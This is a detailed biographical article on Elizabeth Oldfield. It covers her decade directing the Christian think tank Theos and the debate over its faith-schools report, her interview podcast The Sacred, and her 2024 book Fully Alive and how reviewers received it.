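# Elizabeth Oldfield: from director of Theos to podcaster and author

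## From the BBC to ten years as director of Theos

Elizabeth Oldfield is a British Christian writer and broadcaster. She directed Theos, a Christian think tank in London, from August 2011 to July 2021. She has hosted the interview podcast The Sacred since 2017 and published the book *Fully Alive* in 2024.

Her first degree was in English and history. She then took a master's at King's College London, which the RSA's speaker biography, *Elizabeth Oldfield*, describes as in theology and she describes as in "Theology and the Arts". She began her career in BBC television and radio, as a researcher according to the magazine Premier Christianity. Oldfield is the only source for her programme credits, which include Radio 4's *Beyond Belief*, a discussion programme about religion, and *Moral Maze*, a debate programme about ethics, as well as documentaries for Radio 3 and Radio 4. She also worked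 for the Church and Media Network, which connects churches with people in the media.

### Theos before 2011

Theos, whose name is Greek for "God", opened on 7 November 2006. Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, and Cardinal Cormac Murphy-O'Connor, then Catholic Archbishop of Westminster, helped launch it and wrote the foreword to its first report, *"Doing God"*, by Nick Spencer. The title was a reply to Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's press chief, who had once cut off a question about Blair's faith by saying "We don't do God". According to Theos' *Archbishops help launch new think tank* (2006), the founders modelled it on secular think tanks such as Demos and the Institute of Economic Affairs. Paul Woolley, the first director, wanted to change the climate of opinion about religion as those think tanks had changed it about politics in the 1980s and 1990s.

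Humanists objected on the first day. Theos had marked its launch with a poll of about 1,000 people, asking whether faith was one of the world's great evils, comparable to smallpox but harder to eliminate. Some 42% agreed and 44% disagreed. Ekklesia's *Theos think tank ‘gives hope to humanists’* (2006) reported that Hanne Stinson, chief executive of the British Humanist Association (BHA), found the numbers encouraging. The two archbishops had called public atheism "an intolerant faith position", and Stinson answered that secularists simply wanted "a level playing field". Ekklesia, itself a Christian think tank, questioned how independent Theos could be, since the Bible Society funded it, two church leaders backed it, and Woolley had previously run the Conservative Christian Fellowship. Woolley said at the launch that Theos belonged to no denomination and was independent of the political parties.

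Theos has kept its connection to the Bible Society. In *Who we are*, the think tank describes itself as part of the British and Foreign Bible Society, which gives it some core funding. Individual donors and charitable trusts supply much of the rest. Theos takes money from governments, companies or denominations only when they hire it for consultancy research, and it names the trusts that fund a report unless a funder asks it not to. The statement is undated and may not match every year of Oldfield's tenure.

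Theos uses this money to publish research, hold debates, comment on the news and run an annual lecture. The lecturers during Oldfield's decade as director included Williams, the Marxist critic Terry Eagleton, the Conservative minister Michael Gove and the philosopher Michael Sandel.

### Appointment and aims

Woolley left in January 2011, and later that year Theos (2011) named Elizabeth Hunter, as sources from that year call Oldfield, as his successor. She was still in her twenties. Ann Holt, the board's chair, said the interview panel had chosen her unanimously and praised her media experience and her understanding of Theos's purpose. Oldfield thought Theos could inform three current debates: the census, the role of faith groups in the "Big Society" (the government's plan to hand more social work to volunteers), and the balance between equality law and religious liberty.

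Oldfield (2021) stated the aim most fully ten years later, in *On moving on*. She wrote that the mission was to argue that religion, and Christianity most of all, is "a gift not a threat", and that the people who most needed to hear this were those least inclined to believe it.

There is little outside evidence about Oldfield's record as a manager. She writes that Best Companies, a firm that rates workplaces, repeatedly accredited her as a three-star or "world class" manager. A biography from the Canadian think tank Cardus repeats the claim in almost the same words, so it hardly counts as confirmation.

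Theos's mission gave it a case to make, and it published reviews of evidence on matters where that case was disputed. In its self-description at the time, Theos rejected the idea that anyone could take a "neutral" view of religion in public life. A declared viewpoint doesn't make a review wrong, but it is a reason to look at what the reviews found and how critics received them.

### Faith schools, 2013

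The clearest case is *More than an Educated Guess*, a report on faith schools that Oldfield wrote with Hartnett and Bailey. In 2013, 6,750 of England's 19,783 state-funded schools, about a third, had a religious character. The Church of England accounted for 68% of these and the Catholic Church for 30%. There were also 41 Jewish, 12 Muslim and five Sikh schools. Oldfield and her co-authors asked whether faith schools divide communities, whether they keep out the poor, whether something about the faith itself improves pupils' results, and whether these schools offer a distinctive kind of education.

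The three authors reviewed academic papers, books, polls and newspaper reports rather than doing fieldwork, and tried to show where the evidence agreed, where it conflicted and where it was lacking. They covered only "voluntary" schools, the long-established kind, which made up about 95% of the total. The governors of a voluntary aided school control admissions and can give every place to children of the faith if there are too many applicants, whereas the local authority usually sets the admission rules for a voluntary controlled school. Most of the public dispute is about aided schools.

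Oldfield and her colleagues saw little cause for alarm about social division. They relied on the Runnymede Trust, a race equality think tank that had found ethnically diverse intakes, and on studies of how school inspectors graded "community cohesion". In one of those studies, faith schools did better than others at secondary level and about the same at primary level. The Church of England carried out that study itself, which is a reason to give it less weight.

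Their answer on admissions was less comfortable for the churches. They found that letting schools choose their own pupils can lead to some sorting by class, with fewer children on free school meals (a common measure of poverty) than would be expected for the neighbourhood. They thought selection by faith was probably only one cause of this. They found that faith schools had a clear advantage in exam results, but it shrank a good deal once researchers allowed for which children the schools had admitted. They found too little research on distinctive education to conclude anything.

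So the report recommended that defenders of faith schools stop using exam results to make their case, and that Christian schools in particular rethink how they select pupils. Oldfield went a little further in an interview with the education weekly *TES*, saying that if more schools gave up or reduced their right to select by religion, "we might then be able to move on with the debate" (Barker, 2013, *Emotive debate over faith schools is overheated warns think tank*).

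The authors had invited responses and printed them with the report. One came from the Catholic Bishop of Nottingham, one from the Anglican Bishop of Oxford, and one from Simon Barrow of the Accord Coalition, which campaigns for inclusive admissions. Church Times' *Theos calls for peace on schools* (2013) called the analysis "fairly even-handed". The BHA did not. In British Humanist Association's *Worse than an educated guess* (2013), which came out on the same day as the report, its chief executive Andrew Copson said that the work "masquerades" as impartial and was "more like apologetics for such schools". Theos answered point by point in a document also titled Theos' *More than an educated guess*. The main exchanges were these:

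- The BHA complained that the report left out academies and free schools, newer types funded directly by central government, which by then made up about half of religious secondary schools. Theos replied that nobody had yet built up comparable research on them, and that most faith schools are primaries.
- The BHA said the authors had missed important research, including recent findings from the Fair Admissions Campaign, of which the BHA was a member. Theos replied that those findings appeared in August, after its cut-off, and supported what the report said about class sorting.
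- The BHA accused the authors of misrepresenting Runnymede and ignoring its conclusions. Theos said it had wanted Runnymede's evidence and not its policy advice. But it accepted that the text "could be clearer" about one quotation, on how Catholic schools help minorities to integrate. The words came from a submission by the Catholic Education Service, and readers could easily have taken them for Runnymede's own finding.
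- The BHA said that faith schools take fewer pupils with special educational needs, and that the report never mentioned it. Theos called this "a fair point" and said the report had kept to a few common public questions.

The Runnymede slip matters more than Theos allowed, because it falls in the chapter that cleared faith schools of dividing communities, where a church body's opinion partly took the place of independent evidence. Theos and the BHA barely disagreed on admissions. The BHA welcomed the call for Christian schools to reassess selection, and Theos said that such a fierce attack on a report that shared some of the BHA's own conclusions showed how overheated the debate had become. The complaint about partial evidence has more merit than the charge of "apologetics", which seems too strong for a review that undercut the churches' favourite argument, the argument from exam results.

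### Voting and well-being, 2014 and 2016

Oldfield is not an author of the other two reports discussed here. Spencer, by then the think tank's research director, led or co-wrote both.

In *Voting and Values in Britain* (January 2014), Spencer and Ben Clements, a politics lecturer at the University of Leicester, asked whether Britain has a religious vote like the one in the United States. They reanalysed the British Election Study, which has surveyed voters at every general election since 1964, and the annual British Social Attitudes survey. They also used responses to 19 statements on subjects such as big business, prison sentences and welfare to place people on three five-point scales of political values.

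They found that Anglicans had preferred the Conservatives to Labour at every election since 1959 except those of 1966 and 1997, while Catholics had generally preferred Labour, except in 1979. In 2010 Anglicans were nearly twice as likely as Catholics to vote Conservative. All groups, religious or not, put the economy first, and hardly anyone named abortion, sexuality or the family as the issue that mattered most to them. Regular worshippers were more supportive of the welfare state than other people, and more willing to see taxes rise to pay for benefits.

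The differences in values are small. In 2011, the averages for all 13 groups lay between about 2.45 and 2.8 on the left-right scale, which runs from 1 to 5. The decline in public support for welfare over a decade was almost always much larger than any gap between religious groups. Clements and Spencer acknowledged this, and warned repeatedly that their samples of non-Christian believers were small.

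Theos' press release, *Anglicans are still 'Tory Party at Prayer'* (2014), was bolder than the report. Its full headline called Muslims "Labour's to lose", and it counted Sikhs as leaning to Labour when the report had them evenly split. Spencer's comment in the release was more careful. He said there were clear alignments between religious and political camps but no religious block votes. The Independent's *Catholics are more likely to vote Labour* carried his comment but wrongly gave the source of the data as a "2010 census". Theos' *Is there such a thing as a Jewish vote?* (2014) reproduces a reply from a researcher on the British Jewish vote, who was pleased that the study drew on their work and agreed that the subject had received far less attention in Britain than in America.

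Two years later, *Is religion good for ‘well–being’?* (Spencer, Madden and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 139 academic studies from the previous three decades. It usefully distinguished several meanings of each term. "Religion" in these studies could mean the label people give themselves, how religious they feel, what they believe, what they do in private, or what they do in a group. "Well-being" could mean feeling good about life, mental health, physical health, or healthy habits such as avoiding alcohol abuse.

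Once they had separated these, the results varied a lot. Spencer (2016), in *Is religion good for you?*, explained that calling oneself a Christian had little or no link with well-being. Belief had a somewhat stronger link, private prayer and scripture reading a stronger one still, and group worship the strongest. The link with physical health was weak and sometimes negative. Spencer suggested that some people turn to religion because they are seriously ill.

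If illness can bring people to prayer, as he suggested, then good health and an active social life may help to bring people to church, though he didn't pursue this. A correlation alone can't show which came first. Spencer nevertheless concluded that religion is "clearly good for you", and told the *Baptist Times* that the evidence of a link was "now overwhelming", as Taylor (2016) reported in *Links between religion*. The second claim is easier to defend than the first. He did address one sceptical reply, that if the benefit comes from being in a group, people could join secular ones. He answered that such groups are hard to keep going, and that religions have an unusual record of lasting.

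### Oldfield's own articles and broadcasts

In her journalism, Oldfield tended to present herself as weighing both sides of a debate while also taking one. Oldfield (2013) wrote in *The Fight About Faith Schools Isn’t Really About Faith School at All*, published in *HuffPost* on the day the faith schools report came out, that supporters and critics were both "over claiming", each citing a different set of studies. She was harshest about the National Secular Society, a campaign group that had run an article linking a terrorist attack in Nairobi to British faith schools, a connection she called "absurd and distasteful".

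Her article in Prospect the next day, *The faith school debate needs to change* (2013), was more critical of her own side. She wrote that church schools began with a concern for the poorest, and that admissions rules that disadvantage poor children betray that history, however unintentionally. She added that schools that wanted to protect a religious ethos had failed to say what it was, or how to keep it without restrictive admissions. She then argued that a school system that plays down every religious and philosophical difference to avoid conflict would be "grey washed" and a poor preparation for a more diverse country. The article applied the "gift not a threat" argument by conceding the fault her opponents had found before asking them to see some value in faith schools.

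Prospect's list of her articles, *Elizabeth Oldfield*, includes a piece against banning gender segregation in universities and a review of *Life After Faith* by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. She also contributed regularly to *Thought for the Day*, the short religious talk in Radio 4's morning news programme, according to the Greenbelt festival's biography, *Elizabeth Oldfield*. In March 2019 she went on Emma Barnett's BBC Radio 5 Live show to discuss violent passages in the Bible, an awkward subject for a Christian spokesperson (Theos, *Elizabeth Oldfield on BBC Radio 5live*, 2019).

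By the end of that year she was giving evidence less weight in settling such arguments. In a December 2019 article for the online magazine *UnHerd*, she credited Francis Spufford's book *Unapologetic* with moving the debate about God away from the Big Bang and formal proofs and towards feelings. She argued that feelings drive most people's deepest decisions, including those about metaphysics.

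## The Sacred podcast since 2017

When she wrote that article, Oldfield had spent two years interviewing people on the similar assumption that it is easier to understand someone's beliefs after hearing about their life. Theos (2017) announced her podcast, The Sacred, on 6 December 2017. The first episode, with the philosopher Jonathan Rowson, came out two days later.

Oldfield had recently returned from maternity leave. She had her son a few weeks before Donald Trump's election in November 2016, and while she was on leave she stayed off social media and tried to ignore public debate. In ChristChurch London's *Sacred Conversations* (2018), an interview for the church's website, she said the hostility she found on her return made her want to write something, until she realised she "didn't know very much". She had learned to ask questions during her years in radio, so she began by interviewing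 people she had already met. According to the trailer for Theos' *The Sacred*, the journalist Hussein Kesvani, who had helped develop the idea, produced the early episodes with No Country Media.

*Listen hard for the sacred story*, a Church Times column of 31 August 2018, is her main early statement of purpose (Oldfield, 2018). Oldfield wasn't sure whether people had become worse at living with difference or whether a more connected world just made the problem easier to see. She explained hostility to difference partly in biological terms. Meeting someone from outside our "tribe" sets off a threat response, she wrote, and stress hormones then push us towards fight (a clever put-down) or flight (not bothering to engage), both of which end the conversation. She therefore saw listening as a skill that takes practice, and read Jesus's instruction to turn the other cheek as a call to override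 both instincts. She ended with Barack Obama, who had told the Guardian that everybody has a "sacred story" about who they are and will share it with someone who seems to care. Obama thought such exchanges built trust and communities, and Oldfield hoped they might also mend "our broken common life".

### How an interview works

Oldfield invites people with what Theos calls "a public voice", such as academics, journalists, playwrights and politicians. She normally begins by asking what the guest holds sacred. She then asks about their childhood and the ideas they grew up with, followed by their work and any changes of mind. Towards the end she turns to public debate, and often asks what the guest wishes other people understood. She adds her own reflections afterwards, and at the end of a series she has usually recorded an episode looking back over all the guests.

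Oldfield tells guests that a sacred value is one they would feel disgusted to be offered money to compromise. It doesn't have to be religious. She has also described it, in what she calls a non-academic way, as "an anchor, a lodestar, a foundation". The sociologist Lois Lee, an early guest, pointed out that these values are so deeply ingrained that people may only discover them when somebody violates them. If guests can't name a value, Oldfield asks about a time when they felt tempted to compromise something deep.

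Most guests manage to name something sacred to them. In *Series Reflection*, a look back at the 2023 series, Oldfield (2023) thought that truth was possibly the most common answer, with love and kindness also coming up "again, and again". The singer Audrey Assad chose the body. Satish Kumar, who was a Jain monk as a child, chose almost every living thing, and Oldfield admitted she didn't know what to make of that, since for her the sacred is something set apart. Her own answer is relationships. She traces it to a time early in her BBC career when she had a broken leg, went to two funerals in a wheelchair and noticed that nobody mentioned the dead person's professional achievements.

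She called these answers "quite a large dataset", though she has drawn impressions from them rather than counts. She also thinks they can help in negotiation, because a negotiator who knows what the other side holds sacred can look for compromises that leave it alone. That seems right, but people who share a sacred value can still disagree about what follows from it. Patrick Deneen, an American political theorist, gave the same answer as Oldfield, relationships, and turned out to have a very different view of politics.

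### Two atheists, 2018

Tom Chivers, a science journalist, appeared in May 2018. He is a physicalist, meaning he thinks everything that exists is physical, and he doesn't believe in free will. He told Oldfield that "literally no one is to blame for anything". She answered partly by describing her own experience of faith, and he said nobody had talked to him about a religious experience before.

Neither Oldfield nor Chivers converted the other. Oldfield told ChristChurch London that she found his outlook "a bit incomprehensible" and that he felt the same about hers, but that this was no reason to hate each other. He had not had a conversation like it before. Two weeks later her guest was Claire Fox, then head of the Institute of Ideas, a debating organisation, who said that denying people's ability to make choices meant "giving up on humanity". Listeners heard both views, and the podcast has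 no way to settle such a question.

Ian Dunt, a political journalist, was harder to interview. He kept telling her that he valued rationality and that her religious listeners wouldn't understand this. This frustrated her, because the idea that religion and reason are opposites takes a long time to unpick. She decided she needed to make her disagreement clear, but that it wasn't her job to educate him or put on a display of apologetics (arguments in defence of the faith). They evidently stayed on good terms, since Dunt later interviewed her for an anniversary episode.

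### Peter Hitchens, 2024

The conservative columnist Peter Hitchens is also a Christian, so his differences with Oldfield are mostly about politics and manner. By June 2024 she was opening with a new question about what it means to be "fully alive", which tied in with her book of that year. Hitchens said he associated being fully alive with exhilaration and fear, and recalled the fall of communism in Prague (transcript in *Peter Hitchens*, Oldfield, 2024).

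Hitchens was reluctant to answer Oldfield's usual questions. When she asked for his sacred values, he said "I don't try to live by values", though he got angriest at attempts to pervert truth or justice. He declined to say more about either. In response to her second question, he agreed that he had at times been tempted to compromise, but when she asked if he would mind talking about those times, he said, "I mind a lot."

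Oldfield moved on to his childhood, and he talked freely about long unsupervised bicycle rides, a naval father whose career ended after the Suez crisis, and teachers who gave way when he pushed. He joined a Trotskyist group in 1968 and left in 1975, after he had reported for a newspaper in Swindon and learned that local Tories and police officers weren't monsters. When she remarked that many young people go through a socialist phase, he called the subject a cliché and asked whether she had "anything else more important to ask about".

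In the best moment of the interview, she replied by asking him for the most generous account he could give of what draws young people to Marxism. He said that anyone who looks at the world with care sees enormous injustice and reasonably wants to reduce it. A hostile question probably would not have drawn that answer from a man who has spent decades attacking the left.

Oldfield was less effective at challenging Hitchens's larger claims. He argued that since nobody can know whether God exists, belief is a choice that follows from desire, and that atheists have simply decided they don't want a creator. Oldfield gave the novelist Somerset Maugham as another example of someone who wanted there to be no God, and asked what had changed Hitchens's own desires. She could have cited a counterexample from the podcast's second episode, in which the comedian Pippa Evans quoted the novelist Julian Barnes: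 "I don't believe in God, but I miss him". Hitchens also said that disdain for the married family in Britain had come to remind him of the Soviet Union. Oldfield sympathised with his horror at a state that turned children against their parents, then asked how quickly he had become a conservative. She did ask whether he ever worried that a column might do harm or that he might be wrong, and he said no.

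### Growth, production and audience

The podcast reached its 25th numbered episode in November 2018. In September 2019 Oldfield recorded a conversation with the comedian Richard Ayoade and the actor Lydia Fox in front of an audience. The pandemic interrupted these live events, but they later resumed, and guests in 2025 included the writer Caitlin Moran.

The podcast app Castbox listed 196 episodes of Theos' *The Sacred* in December 2024. My Podcast Data listed 242 on 6 July 2026, and at least five more had appeared by early November. These totals overstate the number of interviews because they include trailers, question-and-answer sessions, a survey request and two versions of an early episode with Francis Spufford.

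Oldfield interviews a wide range of guests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2020 she interviewed, in turn, Jay Hulme, a transgender poet; Mary Harrington, a critic of progressive politics; Adam Wagner, a human rights barrister who said the idea of the sacred made him nervous; Willie Jennings, a theologian of race; and Ed West, a conservative journalist. In 2025 Theos released interviews with James Orr, a conservative philosopher who voted for Brexit, and Jonathan Rauch, a gay atheist who thinks liberal democracy needs Christianity.

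Theos still produces *The Sacred*, five years after Oldfield stopped being director of Theos. By November 2026, the podcast's credits on Apple Podcasts also listed Comment, a magazine published by Cardus, as a partner. The funders listed were the Jerusalem Trust, which supports Christian causes, and the Open Society Foundations, the network founded by the financier George Soros.

The size of the podcast's audience is hard to estimate. Christianity Today (2025) said the podcast had "a large audience" but gave no number. On Castbox alone, Theos had 613 subscribers and 19,525 plays in 2025. In the week to 6 July 2026, the podcast ranked between 18th and 36th in Apple's British chart for "relationships", a narrow category. Apple's listing showed an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 91 ratings. These figures suggest a loyal audience of modest size, but that is a guess without download figures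 from Theos.

### Does it increase empathy?

According to Greenbelt's biography, Oldfield "contributes to a growth in empathy" through the podcast. She gives a plausible account of how this might work. She says that when someone she has come to dislike mentions a struggle or a worry, her "heart softens instantly", and she hopes listeners feel the same when they hear that a guest's life has not been easy.

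The evidence that the podcast makes listening easier is thin, though. In her 2018 column, Oldfield appealed to research on the threat response without naming any, and such research would only explain why people find listening hard. In *Sacred Reflection* (Oldfield, 2022), she mentioned two encouraging messages from listeners. One had begun a "Sacred style intentional friendship" with someone of another generation, religion and race. Another, who worked with government in Australia on international conflicts, said the podcast steadied them. A reviewer quoted in Chartable's *Thoughtful, brave conversations* found it "extra encouraging" to learn something from a guest outside their own "tribe".

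These people chose to listen, and may well have been unusually open already. Hitchens said in his interview that readers mostly go to columnists for reassurance about opinions they already hold. The same could be true of people who enjoy hearing thoughtful disagreement. A proper test would compare changes in listeners' attitudes with changes among similar people who hadn't listened, and check whether any warmth towards one guest extended to others with the same views.

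A podcast also differs from what Obama described, which was an exchange in which someone tells their story because the other person cares. Oldfield and her guests have that exchange, and she says many guests have become friends, but listeners only overhear it. The friendship that the first listener wrote to her about is better evidence than kind reviews because it involved doing something, but it is a single case.

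### Platforms and politeness

Several of the strongest objections to Oldfield's approach have come up on the podcast. Jennings spoke about why anger can be a force for good, a challenge to Oldfield's aim of escaping "self-righteous rage". Deneen saw politics as a fight that somebody wins and didn't seem troubled by that. Oldfield later wished she had asked him whether he saw the rest of life the same way.

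In her 2022 reflection, Oldfield argued that shouting at people and calling them names doesn't change their minds, and said that many guests had agreed. Their agreement isn't surprising, given who accepts an invitation to this kind of interview. Angry campaigners often aren't trying to persuade their opponents. They may want to rally supporters or put pressure on a government, and private warmth does neither. The political theorist Teresa Bejan, whom Oldfield (2018) interviewed about civility and religious toleration, was more moderate. She said that disagreement is disagreeable, but that people can respond with something other than outrage.

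The worry about giving contested guests a platform is clearest in the case of Paul Kingsnorth, a writer with misgivings about vaccines. He complained on the podcast that people dismissed him as an anti-vaxxer however carefully he explained his position. Looking back, Oldfield sympathised and feared that she had partly misrepresented him herself. She was concerned with fairness to Kingsnorth and didn't discuss whether his worries were justified, which matters more to a listener deciding whether to get vaccinated.

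Her main answer to such objections is religious. She calls listening to people unlike herself "an act of resistance" against a society that makes it easy to hate, and points out that in the Gospels Jesus seeks out the most despised person in the room. This is a good reason for a Christian to befriend an outcast, but a weaker one for broadcasting interviews with newspaper columnists and others whom Oldfield chooses because they already have a public voice. A more practical defence is that some people will talk on the podcast but not in a combative setting. The filmmaker Myriam Francois, a guest in 2020, explained why she no longer took part in debates that she called religious bear-baiting.

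In April 2025, after the interviews with Orr and Matthew Elliott, who ran the official campaign for Brexit, Theos released a 13-minute reflection by Oldfield called "Don't Stop Listening to Conservative Voices". She acknowledged that some listeners were finding it harder to hear people they disagreed with, and asked them to keep listening.

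## Leaving Theos and writing Fully Alive, 2021 to 2024

Oldfield announced on 26 March 2021, in *On moving on*, that she was stepping down as director of Theos. She wrote that she had led it for a decade and believed that "healthy organisations should resist becoming too associated with a single person". She had no "bigger, flashier role" to go to. She felt "a strong sense from God" that she should resist the pull of status and safety, and wanted to wait and see what emerged. She left that July but kept the podcast.

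She later gave a more personal account in her book, which the Christian magazine Plough excerpted as *Taking a Tech Sabbath* (2024). During the pandemic she had tried to hold the organisation together over Zoom while worrying about its money and its staff. She developed a twitch in her left eye and back pain so bad that she held most of her meetings lying down. From January 2021 the phrase "Stop and rest" came to her every time she prayed, which she says readers are welcome to call intuition or listening to her body. By February she had decided to leave, although she was the main earner in her family and had no plan. This account is consistent with the statement, which called the past year "bruising" but did not reveal how unwell she had been.

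When she posted the statement on LinkedIn, strangers wrote that it was a relief to read, and three people told her she had inspired them to quit their own jobs. In *What does it mean to be fully alive?*, she told the Baptist minister Shaun Lambert that for about six months she did very little professional work apart from the podcast, which took a day and a half a week.

Theos named Chine McDonald as Oldfield's successor in October. McDonald was then head of community fundraising and public engagement at the charity Christian Aid and was due to start in January 2022, according to Fulcrum's *Theos announces Chine McDonald as new Director* (2021).

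### Independent work

Oldfield then made a living from several kinds of work. Her website offers speaking, coaching and consultancy. According to a biographical note from The Habit, she has written a regular column for UnHerd and articles for the Financial Times, The Times, The Guardian and other publications, and has guest lectured at the University of Birmingham. Some of the journalism dates from her years at Theos. On 14 June 2023, eleven months before her book Fully Alive came out, she invited visitors to her website to subscribe to her Substack newsletter of the same name.

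By 2024 she was also a senior fellow at Theos and a contributing editor at Comment. According to the publisher's biography reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's, she also chaired Larger Us, a group that helps campaigners bridge divides. The biographical notes consulted don't give starting dates for these roles.

Her role at Larger Us is the closest to her podcast. Its founder, Alex Evans, had campaigned for Britain to stay in the European Union and came to think that his work was deepening the country's divisions. In 2018 he started a research project on the psychology of politics, which took its present name in early 2021, according to Second Renaissance's *Larger Us*. Evans thinks polarisation depends partly on whether people feel threatened or secure, much as Oldfield had written in her 2018 column. An undated episode of the Larger Us podcast introduces her as a senior adviser, which was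 probably an earlier role. In 2024 she and Evans presented an episode of The Sacred about Daryl Davis, a blues musician who has spent decades befriending members of the Ku Klux Klan.

### The book and its idea of sin

Hodder & Stoughton published *Fully Alive: Tending to the Soul in Turbulent Times* in Britain on 23 May 2024, and Brazos Press published it in the United States five days later. The title comes from a line attributed to Irenaeus, a second-century bishop: "The glory of God is a human being fully alive."

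Oldfield wrote the book for people who are curious about what Christianity can teach them but mostly aren't looking for a faith. She wanted it to be an antihistamine for readers allergic to religion. She calls herself a "contentedly failed atheist", having lost her faith while working at the BBC and regained it among Christians who didn't mind her questions. Until the last chapter she prints the word God in square brackets, so that readers can bring their own ideas to it. She offers them "spiritual core strength", a steadiness she thinks people will need if climate change and political conflict get worse.

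Sin is an unlikely starting point for such readers. Oldfield borrows Francis Spufford's description of it as the human propensity to mess things up (he uses a stronger verb). Being fully alive means connection, she writes, and "my definition of sin is everything working against that", as Plough quotes her in its review. She told Sam Pressler, in *We are relational creatures trying to live as if we're not*, that people are made for right relationship with their own souls, each other, the earth and God, and that sin turns them in on themselves, an image she takes from Augustine and Luther. She finds the idea a relief because it names a tendency that everyone has and can grow out of, without attaching shame to it.

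Unbelievers can accept most of this definition, since only one of the four relationships involves God. Connection can be harmful, though, as it can be between members of a gang. The word "right" deals with that problem, but Oldfield then has to explain which relationships are right. She takes her answer from Jesus's summary of the law, to love God and one's neighbour.

### From wrath to lust

Each of the seven main chapters takes one deadly sin, finds its modern form and recommends something to practise instead. The chapter on wrath treats polarisation as the modern form and recommends peacemaking. Oldfield had agreed to represent religion at a left-wing political gathering, where people were rude and dismissive. She noticed that she was putting them in the category "Not Like Me", which she takes from the author Jon Yates. She then tried to follow the Sermon on the Mount, went back into the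 conversation and found that her supposed enemies were "walking worlds of meaning". She recommends standing one's ground, loving one's enemies, and breaking a cycle of retaliation by asking "Can we start again?" She also separates wrath from righteous anger, which partly accommodates Willie Jennings's defence of anger on the podcast.

Oldfield interprets avarice as "stuffocation", the feeling of having too many things, and her remedies are gratitude and giving money away. She interprets envy as anxiety about status, which she contrasts with "belovedness", the sense of already being loved. In the chapter on gluttony, she looks for awe and ecstasy as better highs than a bottle of wine or a tub of ice cream. The chapter on lust moves from objectification to what she calls "sexual humanism".

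### Acedia, from the phone to the sabbath

Her method is easiest to follow in the chapter on acedia (from the Greek for "without care"), the older and broader idea behind sloth. In *How I managed to stop myself pinging around*, an extract in the Church Times, Oldfield (2024) returns to the funerals that convinced her that relationships should come first. She still believes this but keeps forgetting it, largely because of her phone. She scrolls while people are trying to talk to her. She installs software that blocks social media, then deletes it and downloads it again several times a day.

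She finds this state described by John Cassian, a monk of the early fifth century. He wrote of brothers who felt listless, kept going in and out of their cells, sighed that nobody was coming to see them and thought the sun was too slow in setting. Oldfield sees the same restlessness in someone hoping for a notification. She accepts that phones can't be the whole cause, since monks had it too. She quotes Dorothy L. Sayers, who complained in 1933 that advertisers tell people never to be satisfied. In her view, the change is in how fast companies have learned to make money from distraction.

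Oldfield argues that the opposite of acedia is attention, a word whose root means stretching towards something. She doesn't think willpower is enough to produce it. She draws on the Rule of St Benedict, the founding guide to Western monastic life, for the idea that a well-ordered day keeps distraction away. Monks set aside time for work, prayer, company and solitude, and they stop work when it is time to pray. Oldfield calls training attention and structuring time "the hidden genius of religions", and says that, "much to my annoyance", the key seems to be repetition.

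She recommends a weekly "tech sabbath". On Friday evening she turns off her phone, tablet and laptop, lights a candle, and asks a housemate to hide the devices for 24 hours. She manages the full day only about half the time. She credits the practice to Judaism and, like the theologian Walter Brueggemann, calls it resistance, because for one day a person's value doesn't depend on what they produce or buy.

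She also describes a disagreement about what the sabbath is for. Philo, a first-century Jewish philosopher, defended it to contemptuous Romans by arguing that rested people work better. The twentieth-century rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel objected that this was the spirit of Aristotle, not of the Bible. Oldfield agrees with Heschel that work should not be the point of rest, but admits that she can sometimes justify a day off to herself only as a way to be more productive.

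The diagnosis will convince most people who own a phone, and the remedy is free to try. But Oldfield still fails half the time, even though she believes in the sabbath and has someone to hide her phone.

### The household as an example

That reliance on a housemate leads to the chapter on pride, which Oldfield treats as individualism. She offers community as the alternative, with her own home as the main example. When she left Theos, her family was already renting with another family and hoping to buy a house to share. They later formed an intentional community in south London, a household whose members choose to live together by shared Christian commitments.

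The members decided what kind of people they wanted to become and then arranged their time to make it more likely. Monks call this a Rule of Life. Oldfield told Pressler that they pray together at 6.45 on three mornings a week, which she loathes at the time and is always grateful for afterwards. They also have a house night, a meeting for household business and a monthly day of fun. All this takes about eight hours a week.

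Oldfield included her household in the book because she thinks people change mainly through relationships in which they feel safe. Her experience after publication gave this view some support. Six months after the launch, she wrote that the individual practices she had recommended had "largely slipped" in her own life. She kept up the ones that other people expected her to turn up for, and she told Lambert that praying with her housemates was what helped when she felt spiritually dry.

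This makes the book harder to use for someone who lives alone. One household is also a small sample, and its members chose each other. Oldfield doesn't claim everyone should live as she does, and she told Pressler that a community can take many forms.

Theos built a series of The Sacred around the book in 2024. In the first episode, *How to Become Fully Alive with Elizabeth Oldfield*, she and the producer Daniel Turner discussed why the word "sin" needed rebranding. In a later episode, her housemates talked about loneliness, pride and the compromises of sharing a home. She also discussed acedia with the writer Sarah Wilson, whose spiritual outlook differs from hers. At the Royal Institution, she joined a panel on God and the meaning of life with Rowan Williams, the philosopher Philip Goff and Alex O'Connor, who became known as an atheist YouTuber.

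### God in the last chapter

In the final chapter, on what she calls "the G-Bomb", Oldfield discusses God directly rather than in brackets. Reviewers disagreed about whether she was arguing for Christianity, both there and in the book as a whole. Peter Crumpler, in *Book of the Month*, thought she had made "a compelling case for Christianity". Plough's reviewer wrote that she wasn't setting out to argue for it. Shaun Lambert, in an earlier review for the Baptist Times, also titled *Fully Alive*, came closest to reconciling the two views. He thought she doesn't try to persuade readers but invites them to live as if God were already caring for them and see whether the world looks different.

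That is still a case for God, but it is based on experience, much as her 2019 article on Spufford was based on feelings. It includes no further argument for someone who tries living this way and notices nothing.

She also explains in this chapter why she has said so little about the crucifixion. She writes, "I don't think I can make it 'useful'". She considers it "Holy Ground", which only people actively seeking faith should approach.

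### Reviews

The first reviews were warm. Rachel Mann (2024), an Anglican archdeacon, called the book "part spiritual memoir and part self-help manual" in *Book review*, published in the Church Times on 17 May. She thought it was excellent because Oldfield considered so carefully what gets in the way of a flourishing life, and she recommended it to people who had found hope in Spufford's *Unapologetic*. Lambert agreed with almost every word of the chapter on acedia and praised the "common sense and bravery" of the one on lust. Emma Fowle (2024), writing in Premier Christianity, recommended the book to both Christians and non-Christians.

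Aaron Damiani, an Anglican pastor in Chicago, had more mixed views. In Christianity Today's *Live Like a Christian, Even if You’re Not Sure What You Believe* (2024), he praised Oldfield as "a generous social weaver" who brought poets, psychologists and philosophers into the conversation. But he thought a Christian book about sin and its cure needed much more about the cross. He wanted to hear from persecuted Christians in China, Egypt and elsewhere, who might explain how the cross helps people forgive their enemies. He wrote that gentle practices were "good as far as they go" but would not break the power of sin.

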